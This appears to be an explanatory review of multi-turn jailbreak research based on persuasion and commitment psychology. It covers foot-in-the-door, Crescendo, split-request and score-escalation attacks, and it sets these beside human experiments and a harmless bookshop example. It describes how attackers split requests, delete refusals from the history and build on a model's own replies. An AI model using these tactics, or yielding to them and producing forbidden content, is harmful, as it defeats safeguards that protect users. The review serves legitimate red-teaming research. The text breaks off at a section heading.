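# Multi-turn jailbreaks that use the psychology of persuasion and commitment

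## What is a psychology-informed multi-turn jailbreak?

A psychology-informed multi-turn jailbreak tries to get forbidden content from a chat model by spreading the request over several messages, with an order or wording based on research into how people influence one another. The two most common ideas are commitment and consistency, the tendency of people to act in line with what they have already said or done, and persuasion tactics, which are named ways of influencing someone, such as appealing to an authority. The attacker, usually a second language model, adapts each new message to the last reply. Researchers build these attacks mainly to find weaknesses in safety training before malicious users do, a practice called red teaming.

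### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, after which it can continue almost any request, harmful or not. Later training teaches it to refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A variant uses ratings from another AI model instead. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. These methods produce a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

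None of this training installs a fixed list of banned topics. Refusal is a learned response to text, so a different text about the same topic can get a different response. Jailbreaks depend on that. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a jailbreak as a prompt that someone designs to get around a system's safeguards and obtain what it would ordinarily refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, turn the same idea into a search problem. Given a target model, a harmful goal G and a judge, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that

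JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

Whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak depends on the target model and the judge.

### Why the conversation history can change a reply

A chat model does not carry the conversation around in its head. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the whole exchange so far, with the new message at the end. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the reply at turn t as

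r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}),

where M is the target model, q_t is the new message and H_{t−1} is the conversation history, meaning every earlier message and every earlier reply. Once the model has replied, the pair (q_t, r_t) joins the history. The model's own output therefore becomes part of its next input.

Users usually want a model to rely on earlier turns, since a request to make something shorter makes no sense without the text to shorten. Attackers exploit the same dependence. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced an early multi-turn attack called Crescendo. They attribute its success to models' tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text the model itself produced. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, provides some supporting evidence, as prompts that look benign alone became effective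 attacks inside a dialogue. However, the single messages in that comparison came from a separate attack generator, so the attacks differed in more than the number of turns.

### A harmless example

Suppose a bookshop instructs its AI assistant never to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. A user who wants the ending asks about the genre, then the themes, then the mood of the last chapter, and only then the ending.

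| Turn | Topic of the question | Conversation history before the reply | What the reply adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genre | Empty | A detective story set within one family |
| 2 | Themes | The genre question and its answer | Loyalty, and betrayal by a relative |
| 3 | Mood of the last chapter | The questions and answers on genre and themes | Sad, because the detective regrets the arrest |
| 4 | The ending | Three questions and three answers, which mention a family, a treacherous relative and a regretted arrest | Either a refusal or the culprit's name |

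The shop's instruction stays the same at every turn, while the history below it grows. By turn 4 the input contains three helpful answers about this book and no refusal. The user can also draw on details from replies 2 and 3 to ask which relative the detective was sorry to arrest, a question the user could not have written before reading those replies. Each request is slightly more sensitive than the one before, which is gradual escalation.

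The earlier answers also reveal part of the secret before the user asks for it. A treacherous relative and a sad arrest already narrow down the suspects. If the assistant names the culprit at turn 4, the history may have weakened its refusal, or the earlier answers may have left little to refuse. Real multi-turn attacks have the same ambiguity.

### What counts as multi-turn

A multi-turn jailbreak pursues its aim over several turns of one conversation. A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, with no earlier conversation. Maple and colleagues test only single-turn attacks.

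An attack is multi-turn only if the target receives the earlier turns along with the new message, so counting messages is not enough to identify one. If the user asks the bookshop's assistant for the ending, gets a refusal, and keeps rewording the question, opening a new conversation each time, until they have sent four messages, they have made four single-turn attacks. The user may have learned something from each refusal, but the target received none of the earlier exchanges.

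Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between advancing to the next turn, retrying the current turn with a reworded message, and restarting from an earlier point. Real attacks mix all three. After a refusal, Russinovich and colleagues edited and resubmitted the message if the chat interface allowed it, and opened a new session if it did not. The attack in *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) deletes a refused query from the history before continuing. A finished transcript can thus contain no refusals even though the attacker discarded several.

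Researchers sometimes disagree about which attacks are multi-turn. In PAIR, for example, one model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. Weng and colleagues list it as single-turn, while Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, mark it as multi-turn. Under the definition used here it is single-turn, because the rewriting model keeps the record of failures and the target gets each new version in a fresh conversation. Anyone pooling published results on "multi-turn attacks" should check how each study classifies PAIR.

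Even a real multi-turn attack may need only part of its history. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful conversations from two automated attacks, dropped the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. In the bookshop example, that would mean sending only the questions about the mood and the ending. On average, about half of the messages were enough to recover the original attack score. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the final message alone, so they could have been single-turn attacks. Wei and colleagues note that the attacker may still have needed the dropped turns to discover what to ask later.

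### How researchers test an attack

Researchers test an attack on a list of forbidden requests, which they often call behaviours. They run the attack on a target model one or more times for each request, and a judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether it obtained the forbidden content. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge decides that it did. If the bookshop's assistant is supposed to keep fifty endings secret and the judge finds that it revealed twenty, the rate is 40%.

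Two public test sets appear throughout this literature. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and provides a standard procedure for running and scoring attacks. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, so that a model cannot look safe by refusing everything.

Errors by the judge can distort measured success rates. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the labels of human experts on 300 pairs of prompts and replies. A rule that searches for set phrases agreed with the human labels only 56% of the time. The best judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt written for the task, agreed 90.7% of the time. Newer judges still make mistakes. Maple and colleagues found in 2026 that language-model judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, which inflates success rates.

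A judge of a multi-turn attack may score only the last reply or the whole conversation. In the bookshop example, the two kinds of judge might well disagree if the assistant gave away most of the plot at turns 2 and 3 and then refused at turn 4. *SEMA* (2026), which presents a method for training attackers, scores only the final reply for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, to control the judge's bias. Zhang and colleagues gave the same attack outputs to different judges and saw the measured success change substantially, because the judges drew the line between partial progress and success in different places.

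The attempt budget, which is how many conversations, queries and search steps an attack may use on one request, matters as much. A larger budget generally raises the success rate, since one successful conversation is usually enough for the request to count as a success. Weng and colleagues allowed three attempts per request and used 16 queries on average. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only 2.46 queries, but this figure covers only the conversation that the search finally selected. The search could run up to 24 trial conversations per request. When Zhang and colleagues held budgets equal, some methods lost much of their advantage.

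### Three uses of psychology

Psychology does three different jobs in this research, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Psychology can help explain why attacks work. In *Foot In The Door*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that a harmful question puts a model into a conflict between helping the user and following its safety rules, and that a jailbreak leads it to resolve the conflict by answering. They compare this conflict to cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their attitudes and actions clash. They say some jailbreaks change the role the model plays, others recast the question as something like fiction or science, and others apply emotional or moral pressure. Their theory is about what happens inside a model, but their experiments mostly measure how often attacks succeed. They also concede that the theory cannot explain jailbreaks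 made of meaningless character strings. Since these strings can also overcome a refusal, a successful attack doesn't prove that the model was persuaded.

Psychology can also supply a rule for ordering requests. People who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one, which is known as the foot-in-the-door effect, so an attacker can start small and escalate. The bookshop user does this, as do the attacks of Wang and colleagues and of Weng and colleagues. An attacker can use the rule without believing anything about the psychology of models. Russinovich and colleagues liken Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door tactic, but they propose that it works because models follow patterns and attend to recent text. The same sequence of questions fits both explanations, so its success doesn't show which is correct.

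The remaining use of psychological theory is as a list of tactics to choose from. Feng and colleagues give an attacking model 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology. At each turn, the attacking model analyses the target's last reply, picks a technique and writes a message. The target sees only these messages and its own earlier replies. Chen and colleagues use 18 factors from several psychological theories, including authority, rapport and the prospect of gain or loss, and search for good combinations over four turns. Switching each factor on or off at each turn gives 2^72 possible plans. A user who told the bookshop's assistant that she was the novel's editor would be using one such tactic. Here the theory is mainly useful for naming the options and making the search manageable, and it could be useful in this way even if it were wrong about why any option works. Feng and colleagues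 say that their approach requires no strong anthropomorphic claims.

### From 2024 to 2026

The persuasion list was first used in single messages. Feng and colleagues credit Zeng and colleagues (2024) with turning a social-science taxonomy of persuasion into jailbreak prompts. In February 2024, Wang and colleagues presented their dissonance account and an automated foot-in-the-door attack, which they tested with 60 questions on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Crescendo followed in April. Weng and colleagues released another foot-in-the-door attack in February 2025 and published it at the EMNLP conference that November. Both groups named their method FITD, so the two are easy to confuse.

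In 2026 the work split into two branches. One built more elaborate attackers. Feng and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning over whole conversations (August), and Chen and colleagues added a simulated setting that stays coherent from turn to turn (September). The other branch began to analyze the components of multi-turn attacks, through controlled comparisons by Zhang and colleagues (May) and replay experiments by Wei and colleagues (October).

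The reported average success rates of the four psychological attacks are 83.9% (Wang and colleagues), 94% (Weng and colleagues), 87.3% (Feng and colleagues) and 79.2% (Chen and colleagues). These figures don't establish a trend because the requests, targets, judges and budgets all differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the target's reply, could change a success rate by up to 30%.

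## What did experiments on people show about commitment and persuasion?

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser of Stanford University introduced the foot-in-the-door effect to psychology with two field experiments published in 1966. In the first, a caller telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the household products they used. Three days later, the caller rang again with a much larger request, asking each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through her cupboards and list every product they found.

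Freedman and Fraser varied what happened in the first call and recorded how many women agreed to the visit. Each group had 36 women.

| Group | First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The woman agreed to answer the questions and answered them | 52.8% |
| Agreement only | She agreed to answer, but the caller did not ask the questions | 33.3% |
| Familiarisation | The caller described the survey and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
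| One contact | None | 22.2% |

Familiarity with the caller made little difference. Most of the increase appeared only when the woman had answered questions in the first call, rather than just agreeing to. The groups were small, however, and the number of women who complied differed by four between the group that agreed without answering and the group that received no first call.

The second experiment separated the two requests further. A researcher went to people's homes and asked them either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different researcher, supposedly from a different organisation, asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard. Of the people who had no first visit, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who were first asked to display a small safe-driving sign.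 In each of the other three groups, where the first request differed from the second in topic, task or both, 47% to 48% agreed.

The petition about the beauty of the state was unrelated to road safety, and the second visitor was a stranger, so neither a new opinion about driving nor an obligation to the first visitor explains why that group agreed so much more often. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had granted the first request came to see themselves as the sort of person who helps with good causes.

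### How large is the effect, and when does it fail?

The 76% figure is famous but unusual. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of foot-in-the-door research and found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or an opposite one. Dillard and colleagues (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving the first request and granting the second was 0.17. If half of the people in a study agreed to the larger request, this correlation would mean that about 58.5% of those who received the first request agreed to the larger one, compared with 41.5% of those who didn't receive it.

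A newer meta-analysis, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), gives a slightly larger figure. It combined 37 results from foot-in-the-door studies that used requests to help, volunteer or donate. People who had agreed to a first request were more willing to grant the second by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), which converts to a correlation of about 0.21. The true effect seems to differ a good deal between studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in ten would be negative, meaning that agreeing to the first request made people less willing to grant the second.

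Even this average might be too high. The studies were small, with a median of 74 participants, and Ferguson and colleagues had no unpublished foot-in-the-door studies to include. One of their statistical checks suggested that results were missing, but another did not.

Jerry Burger's 1999 review found that a first request had a stronger effect on compliance with a second when people carried out the first, when it took more than minimal effort, and when the second continued it. The effect was weaker when people learned that few others had granted the first request. Because effort matters, a trivial first request may do very little, so the gentlest possible opening may not be the best way to begin an attack.

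The effect of timing is less settled. Dillard and colleagues found that the delay between requests made no difference. But Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) found that when the same person made the second request immediately after the first, people agreed less often than those who heard only the second request. Averaging over studies with different requesters could hide such a reversal.

Dillard and colleagues also concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic, meaning a request to help others or a good cause. Ferguson and colleagues also found, across 132 results, no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. People were instead somewhat more likely to do something good after behaving badly, as if to compensate.

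They did find that people who had first done something good were more likely to do something bad next, an effect called moral licensing. This seems to fit a jailbreak that moves from harmless help to forbidden help better than consistency does. However, the effect shrank to about zero when they corrected for missing studies.

The human evidence therefore applies poorly to multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the same user makes every request, usually with no delay, and the final request is for something harmful. If language models behaved as people do, these experiments would give little reason to expect a large foot-in-the-door effect. But a model may respond to earlier turns for reasons that have no human counterpart.

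### Why would a small act change a later decision?

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort after acting against a belief. They can't undo the act, so the easiest way to reduce the discomfort is often to change the belief, and the changed belief then makes similar acts easier.

In the best-known test, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do a very dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to +5, while those paid $20 rated it −0.05. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but $1 left the students with a conflict that they resolved by deciding the task hadn't been so bad.

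Daryl Bem thought discomfort wasn't needed to explain the results. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done and whether anything forced them to do it. Someone who signs a petition without pay or pressure would conclude that she must care about such causes, and would draw on that conclusion when she gets the next request. Bem had people listen to a recording that described one participant, who was paid either $1 or $20. Their guesses at the participant's ratings followed the same pattern as the real ratings, though the listeners had no dissonance of their own to reduce.

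For a while the two theories seemed to predict the same results. Zanna and Cooper (1974) distinguished between them by giving people a placebo. People who believed the pill would make them tense did not change their attitudes after writing against their own views, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This result favours Festinger's theory, since Bem's gives tension no role. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) then proposed that dissonance explains attitude change after acts people find objectionable, while self-perception explains it after acts they find acceptable.

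On that division, the foot-in-the-door effect fits mostly under Bem's theory, since hardly anyone feels torn about answering questions on soap. Dissonance could still play a part later, if refusing the larger request would clash with having granted the smaller one. The evidence for dissonance theory is also weaker than its fame suggests. Vaidis and colleagues published a replication in 2024 in which 39 laboratories tested almost 4,900 people. People who freely chose to write an essay against their own views changed their attitudes no more than people who were given little choice. Writing such an essay did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral one, but the theory had held that free choice was crucial to the effect.

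Experiments on self-perception have also had mixed results. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) telephoned people and asked them to answer either 8 questions, which almost everyone would agree to, or 50, which almost everyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30. Agreement was highest among people who had granted the small request and lowest among those who had refused the large one, as one would expect if people learn about themselves from refusing as well as from helping. A later field experiment by Dillard, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990), varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. It found that self-inference was a viable explanation, with reservations about the strict form of Bem's theory.

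Outside the foot-in-the-door literature, Ferguson and colleagues found that doing one good act had an average effect of almost exactly zero on whether people did another when given the chance. If good acts teach people that they are good, we would expect consistency in these experiments too. They concluded that existing theories could not readily explain their results. Foot-in-the-door studies always escalate from a smaller request to a larger one, while the other studies often do not, but they could not test whether this difference mattered.

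Robert Cialdini's consistency principle is looser than either theory. It is the idea that people want to be consistent and to look consistent to others, so once they have taken a position they feel pressure to stand by it. The pressure is strongest when the commitment was active, public, effortful and freely chosen. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much people valued consistency and found the foot-in-the-door effect mainly in those who valued it highly. This supports the principle but limits it, because the motive seems to vary from person to person. The study doesn't show whether language models have such a motive.

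The principle also covers low-balling, in which the deal gets worse after the person has agreed. Burger and Caputo (2015) describe a car salesperson who agrees on a price and then "discovers" that the real cost is $500 higher. The buyer is more likely to accept the higher price than someone who heard it at the start. In a 1978 experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 56% of students who had already agreed to take part in a study stuck to their agreement when they learned that it began at 7 a.m., while only 31% agreed when they heard the time first. Burger and Caputo note that not every low-ball study finds the effect, but the design is useful because it separates the effect of the commitment from the effect of anything the person learned by making it.

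### Starting with a request that people refuse

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then retreats to the smaller request they intended from the start.

Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to accompany a group of juvenile delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. Other students were first asked to work as unpaid counsellors for two hours a week over at least two years. They all refused, but 50% agreed to the zoo trip when the requester then asked them. A third group heard both options described and could choose either. In that group, 25% agreed to the trip, so hearing about the larger commitment explained only part of the increase.

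Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) use the comic strip *Blondie* to illustrate two competing explanations for why people agree to a small request after refusing a larger one. Blondie asks her husband whether she may keep a new hat, dress and pair of shoes. He refuses, so she asks to keep only the hat, and he agrees. The hat may have seemed cheap next to the whole outfit, or he may have felt that he should make a concession in return for hers. Cialdini's group favoured the second explanation, reciprocity, and in a second experiment they found that making the larger request first no longer helped when a different person made the smaller one.

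Genschow and colleagues directly replicated the zoo experiment in 2021 and found similarly high compliance, according to FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an open-science group's database of replications. They wrote in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that their further analyses supported the reciprocity explanation.

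People agree to requests more readily than they carry them out. Feeley and colleagues pooled 35 years of studies in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) and found that the door-in-the-face technique had a correlation of 0.126 with agreeing to a request. Its correlation with doing what was asked was 0.052, which was not statistically significant.

The foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques suggest different ways to handle refusals in a chat. If earlier refusals make later ones more likely, as Snyder and Cunningham's results suggest, an attacker should remove them from the conversation history, as the attack by Weng and colleagues does. If a visible retreat to a smaller request creates an obligation, the attacker should leave the refusal in place and ask for less. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same final request with and without the earlier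 refusal and comparing how often the target model answers.

### Recognising a tactic and thinking about the message

People learn how salespeople, advertisers and acquaintances try to influence them. In Friestad and Wright's Persuasion Knowledge Model (1994), they draw on this knowledge, along with what they know about the topic and the persuader, when someone tries to persuade them. Once they realise that a friendly remark is a sales tactic, its meaning changes, so that a compliment makes them wonder what the other person wants.

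People who recognize a persuasion tactic don't always resist it. A shopper may notice a sales tactic and still buy the coat because she wanted it anyway. She also has to notice the tactic. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people busy with another task were less likely to suspect a flattering salesperson's motives, unless those motives were obvious. This suggests that a tactic works best when the target is distracted.

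Attention is also central to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take the central route, in which they are persuaded by strong arguments but not weak ones. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on simpler cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

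Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told students that their university might introduce a new final examination. Some students thought it might begin the next year, and others thought it was ten years away. The students who might have to take it responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. The others responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a secondary-school class.

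The model helps sort persuasion tactics. An appeal to evidence gives the listener something to evaluate, while an appeal to authority may work because the listener evaluates very little. But a speaker's expertise can also count as evidence for a person who is thinking carefully, so a given tactic may not always take the same route, in people or in a language model.

### Four predictions for a language model

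These theories are about people, but they imply comparisons that researchers can run on a target model, such as the bookshop's assistant from the earlier example.

1. **Early small requests matter.** This comes from the foot-in-the-door research, and dissonance, self-perception and the consistency principle all agree on it. The assistant should reveal the ending more often after it has answered smaller questions than when a user asks for the ending straight away. Removing the early turns, as Wei and colleagues did in their replay tests, should lower the success rate. A drop would not show which of the theories is correct.

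2. **One's own act matters more than another's.** This is Bem's prediction, because a person learns about her own attitudes from what she herself has done. The experimenter would keep the earlier answers word for word and change only who gave them. In one version they appear as the assistant's own replies, and in the other the user pastes them in as the work of another bookseller. If both versions work equally well, self-perception is not needed to explain the result.

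3. **A recognised tactic loses force.** This follows from the Persuasion Knowledge Model. An assistant that has just read a description of gradual escalation should give way less often when a user tries it. The comparison needs a second warning, equally stern but about something else, because any warning might make the assistant more cautious. It also needs some harmless questions, to check that the assistant has not simply begun refusing everything.

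4. **Commitment works apart from the information gained on the way.** This comes from Cialdini's consistency principle, and low-balling is its closest human test. In the bookshop, the earlier answers also gave the user clues about the culprit. To rule those out, the experimenter could have the assistant answer early questions about a different novel. If it then reveals the ending more often than with no earlier turns, the user's clues cannot be the reason, though the model might still be continuing a pattern of helpful answers without anything like a commitment.

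## How do attacks based on commitment change the next query?

In an attack based on commitment, each answer is meant to make the target model more likely to grant the next request. The published designs differ in how much the next request depends on the target's last reply. One sends five prewritten messages regardless of the replies. Two others adapt mainly to refusals, and another builds each new question from the previous answer.

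### Jailbreaks as a way to ease a conflict

Wang and colleagues presented the earliest of these attacks in February 2024, along with a theory of why jailbreaks work. They collected well-known jailbreaks from forums, blogs and papers, and argued that these get the model to answer by easing the conflict between helping the user and obeying the safety rules.

The model's normal role is to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a jailbreak can give it a different one. The new role may be a character with no moral limits, or someone like a detective, who has a legitimate reason to deal with crime. Either way, answering no longer conflicts with the model's role. In the bookshop example, a user might ask the assistant to play a critic whose job is to discuss endings.

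A jailbreak can also present the question as research, programming or fiction. For example, the request for the ending might become part of a study of how detective novels conclude. According to Wang and colleagues, this removes the question's moral content, so answering it doesn't seem to break any rule.

Finally, a jailbreak can pressure the model with flattery, threats or an invented emergency. The user might claim that a friend will lose his job unless she learns who the culprit is. Unlike the other two methods, this makes refusing look worse without making the answer more acceptable under the rules.

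The scheme is a tidy way to sort jailbreaks, but Wang and colleagues fitted the theory to prompts already known to work. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a similar account without psychology in *Jailbroken*. They argued that developers train models towards several objectives, such as following instructions and staying safe, and that these can conflict. For example, training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so an attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing the harmful request. Wang and colleagues cite this paper for the conflict between helping and safety, and add the idea that the model experiences something like dissonance and acts to reduce it.

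The two accounts often cover the same cases. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses requests made "for research purposes" as an example of competing objectives, while Wang and colleagues list scientific framing as a way to change how the model interprets the question. The success of such a request is therefore no reason to prefer the psychological account.

### Splitting a request that the model refuses

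Wang and colleagues based their own attack on Bem's self-perception theory. They argue that a model that has granted a small request sees itself as willing to cooperate, and grants the next request to stay consistent with that. The appeal to consistency is closer to Festinger's cognitive dissonance theory, since Bem's theory doesn't require discomfort about inconsistency, but the attack doesn't depend on which theory is right.

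The attack begins with the forbidden question. If the target refuses, the attack splits the question into smaller requests and sends them in order. Accepted requests and their replies join the conversation history, and the attack splits refused requests again. It also splits the last request in a series if the target accepted it without producing the forbidden content. A judge model checks every reply for refusal and for the forbidden content. The version that Wang and colleagues tested allows up to three layers of splitting.

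Suppose the bookshop user asks for the ending and the assistant refuses. She splits the question in two, asking who the suspects are and then which of them had a motive. The assistant answers the first question but refuses the second, so she splits that one too, asking how each suspect knew the victim and who gained from the death. The history now contains several answers and no refusals.

The attack makes a large request, is refused, and then makes smaller requests, the same order as in the door-in-the-face technique. But it leaves the refused request and the refusal out of the conversation history, so the target receives a foot-in-the-door sequence, with no large request or concession.

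The attack adapts to the target's replies in only a limited way. A refusal triggers a split, but the splitting step receives only the text of the refused request, not anything the target has revealed so far. Two targets that refused the same requests would get much the same questions next, even if one had given detailed answers and the other vague ones.

Splitting also works better for some requests than for others. Wang and colleagues found that attacks seeking hate speech took more turns and succeeded less often than attacks in other categories. They suggest this is because the harm in hateful text lies largely in its emotional tone, which is hard to divide into steps, while a technical question has parts that an attacker can ask about separately.

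### Were the gradual steps or the fiction responsible?

The procedure can use any method of splitting. Wang and colleagues illustrate and test one that asks the target to help invent a novel. The requests cover the setting, a villain and the plot, and the forbidden question reappears as one for the villain to answer.

This makes the results hard to interpret, because the attack combines gradual steps with several of the mechanisms that the same paper uses to explain other jailbreaks. The paper lists fiction as a way to change how a model sees a question. Answering as a villain is close to role-playing, which according to the paper changes how a model sees itself. One of the later splits also gives the request a worthy purpose.

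Separating the steps from the fiction would take four versions of the attack. In the bookshop, the user could

- ask for the ending directly,
- work towards it through smaller questions,
- ask for it in one message, as part of a story she wants the assistant to write, or
- develop that story over several turns and have a character reveal the ending.

Wang and colleagues compare the first and last of these, asking directly and using their attack. If the target refuses the direct question but answers at the end of the story, either the steps or the story alone may have made the difference. They also tried simpler ways of splitting the question, but all of them kept the plot. Adding a setting or a villain raised the success rate, but each addition brought both another step and more fiction.

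The experiment shows that an attack that combined gradual steps with fiction could succeed against the models of early 2024, but not how well gradual steps work by themselves.

### A series of requests written in advance

Weng and colleagues kept the gradual steps but didn't rely on role-play. Before the conversation starts, a second language model writes a series of requests that lead up to the forbidden one, each a little more harmful than the last. In the main experiments, the series had twelve levels. The attack sends the requests in order and keeps each request and its reply in the history unless the reply is a refusal.

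If the target refuses, the attack deletes the refused request and checks whether the target really did what the previous request asked. Its next step depends on the result.

If the target's answer before the refusal was complete, the attack treats the refused request as too large a step. The second model writes a request that falls between the last one the target accepted and the one it refused. If the target refuses this too, the attack rewords it. If the answer before the refusal was evasive or incomplete, the attack prompts the target to revise that answer to fit the earlier request more closely. The revised answer then joins the history.

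In the bookshop example, the series of questions might run from genre to themes, then to the mood of the last chapter, and finally to the ending. Suppose the assistant describes the mood but refuses to give the ending. If it described the mood in detail, the user next asks something between the two, such as whether the detective had suspected the right person all along. If it said only that the chapter was "memorable", the user asks for a proper description of the mood before going further.

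Asking for a revision fits commitment theory, because a vague answer commits the target to very little, and in people the effect is stronger when the first request takes some effort. However, the revision also adds more detailed text about the forbidden topic to the conversation history, which could help the attack even if commitment plays no role. The attack also isn't a pure test of gradual escalation, since it relies on corrections and rewording as well as small steps.

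The paper's text describes the in-between request as a bridge to the one that the target refused, but the published algorithm moves straight on to the next level and never repeats the refused request. If the code does the same, some conversations contain a larger jump than a smooth series would.

Weng and colleagues rely on the claim that people who commit a small unethical act become more likely to commit a larger one, which is a stronger claim than the ordinary foot-in-the-door effect. They cite Freedman and Fraser's experiment with safe-driving signs, but the people in that experiment were agreeing to support a good cause. Ferguson and colleagues also found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another.

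A harmless opening may not help at all. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models and found that answering one factual question first made all of them less likely to grant the request that followed. However, the requests were for negative opinions about institutions, and each came directly after the factual question. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a single friendly opening question than against a long series of steps.

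Weng and colleagues say that their attack differs from Wang's because it uses a graded series instead of role-play, handles refusals better, and uses the conversation history. The last claim seems to be wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues treat each query as independent, but Wang's published algorithm adds each accepted request and its reply to the history and sends that history with later requests. The actual difference is that Wang's attack leaves the replies as they are, while Weng's checks them and sometimes has the target rewrite one.

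Weng and colleagues also tested attacks that don't adapt to the target. They took finished histories from attacks that had adapted to one model and gave them to other models as fixed scripts, with the first model's answers presented as each new model's own.

### Questions built from the last answer

Russinovich and colleagues released Crescendo in 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The attacker opens with a general question related to the forbidden task, then reads each answer and asks a follow-up question about something in it, rather than using a series of requests prepared in advance.

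In the bookshop example, the Crescendo user's next question depends on the assistant's answer. If the assistant says that the last chapter is sad because the detective regrets an arrest, she would ask about the arrest. If it says that the book closes with a wedding, she might ask which guest was missing. In the attack by Weng and colleagues, the next question would be the same in both cases, because the second model wrote it before the conversation began.

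The follow-up questions also tend to refer to the target's own words, so the user rarely has to name what she wants. Russinovich and colleagues consider this important. In one small test of getting a model to use a swear word, success became very unlikely when the last question named the word instead of referring back to it.

A tool called Crescendomation automates the attack, which was first carried out by hand. GPT-4 writes the questions, and the tool keeps two records of each conversation. The history that the target reads contains only the questions it answered and its answers. The attacker's record also contains the refused questions, summaries of the answers, and a judge's estimate of how close each answer came to the goal. After a refusal, the tool deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's record, so GPT-4 can avoid the same mistake.

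Crescendo gives GPT-4 a fixed set of instructions, made up of a general description of the method and examples of successful attacks. The main experiments also limited each conversation to ten rounds and ten rewordings after refusals. Weng and colleagues criticise Crescendo for depending on examples written by people. The examples show GPT-4 what a successful conversation looks like, but they don't determine the questions it writes for a particular target.

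Crescendo also isn't based on a psychological theory in the way the other attacks are. The original paper mentions the foot-in-the-door technique only in passing, but Russinovich and Salem give psychology a larger role in a later article, *Crescendo* (2025). They discuss why the attack works under a heading about the psychology of prompts and write that people, "and apparently LLMs", comply more readily with a large request after a small one.

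Their evidence hardly supports this comparison. They gave a model a friendly sentence, added increasingly angry ones, and found that the model became more likely to continue the text with a swear word. The researchers wrote all of those sentences, so the model had no earlier commitment of its own to stay consistent with.

### Escalating by score

Crescendomation shows the judge's scores to the model that writes the questions, which can use them as it sees fit. Other attacks turn the score into a rule. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper about a defence, describes attacks that count a turn as progress only if the judge gives the new reply a higher score than every earlier one:

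s_i > max(s_1, …, s_{i−1}),

where s_i is the harmfulness score of the reply at turn i. In X-Teaming, one of the attacks that the paper studies, the attacker keeps refining a query within the same turn if the first version doesn't raise the score.

The paper relates this scoring rule to the foot-in-the-door effect, but the rule requires the replies to become more harmful, while the attack by Weng and colleagues makes the requests more harmful according to a plan. Under the rule, the requests can take any form that produces more harmful replies. A bookshop user who followed it would mark each answer by how much of the plot it revealed, and would keep rewording her question until an answer beat the best mark so far. She wouldn't need a theory of commitment, but she would need accurate marks. If a vague answer got a high mark by mistake, she would build on it as though it had revealed part of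 the plot.

### Scripts that ignore the replies

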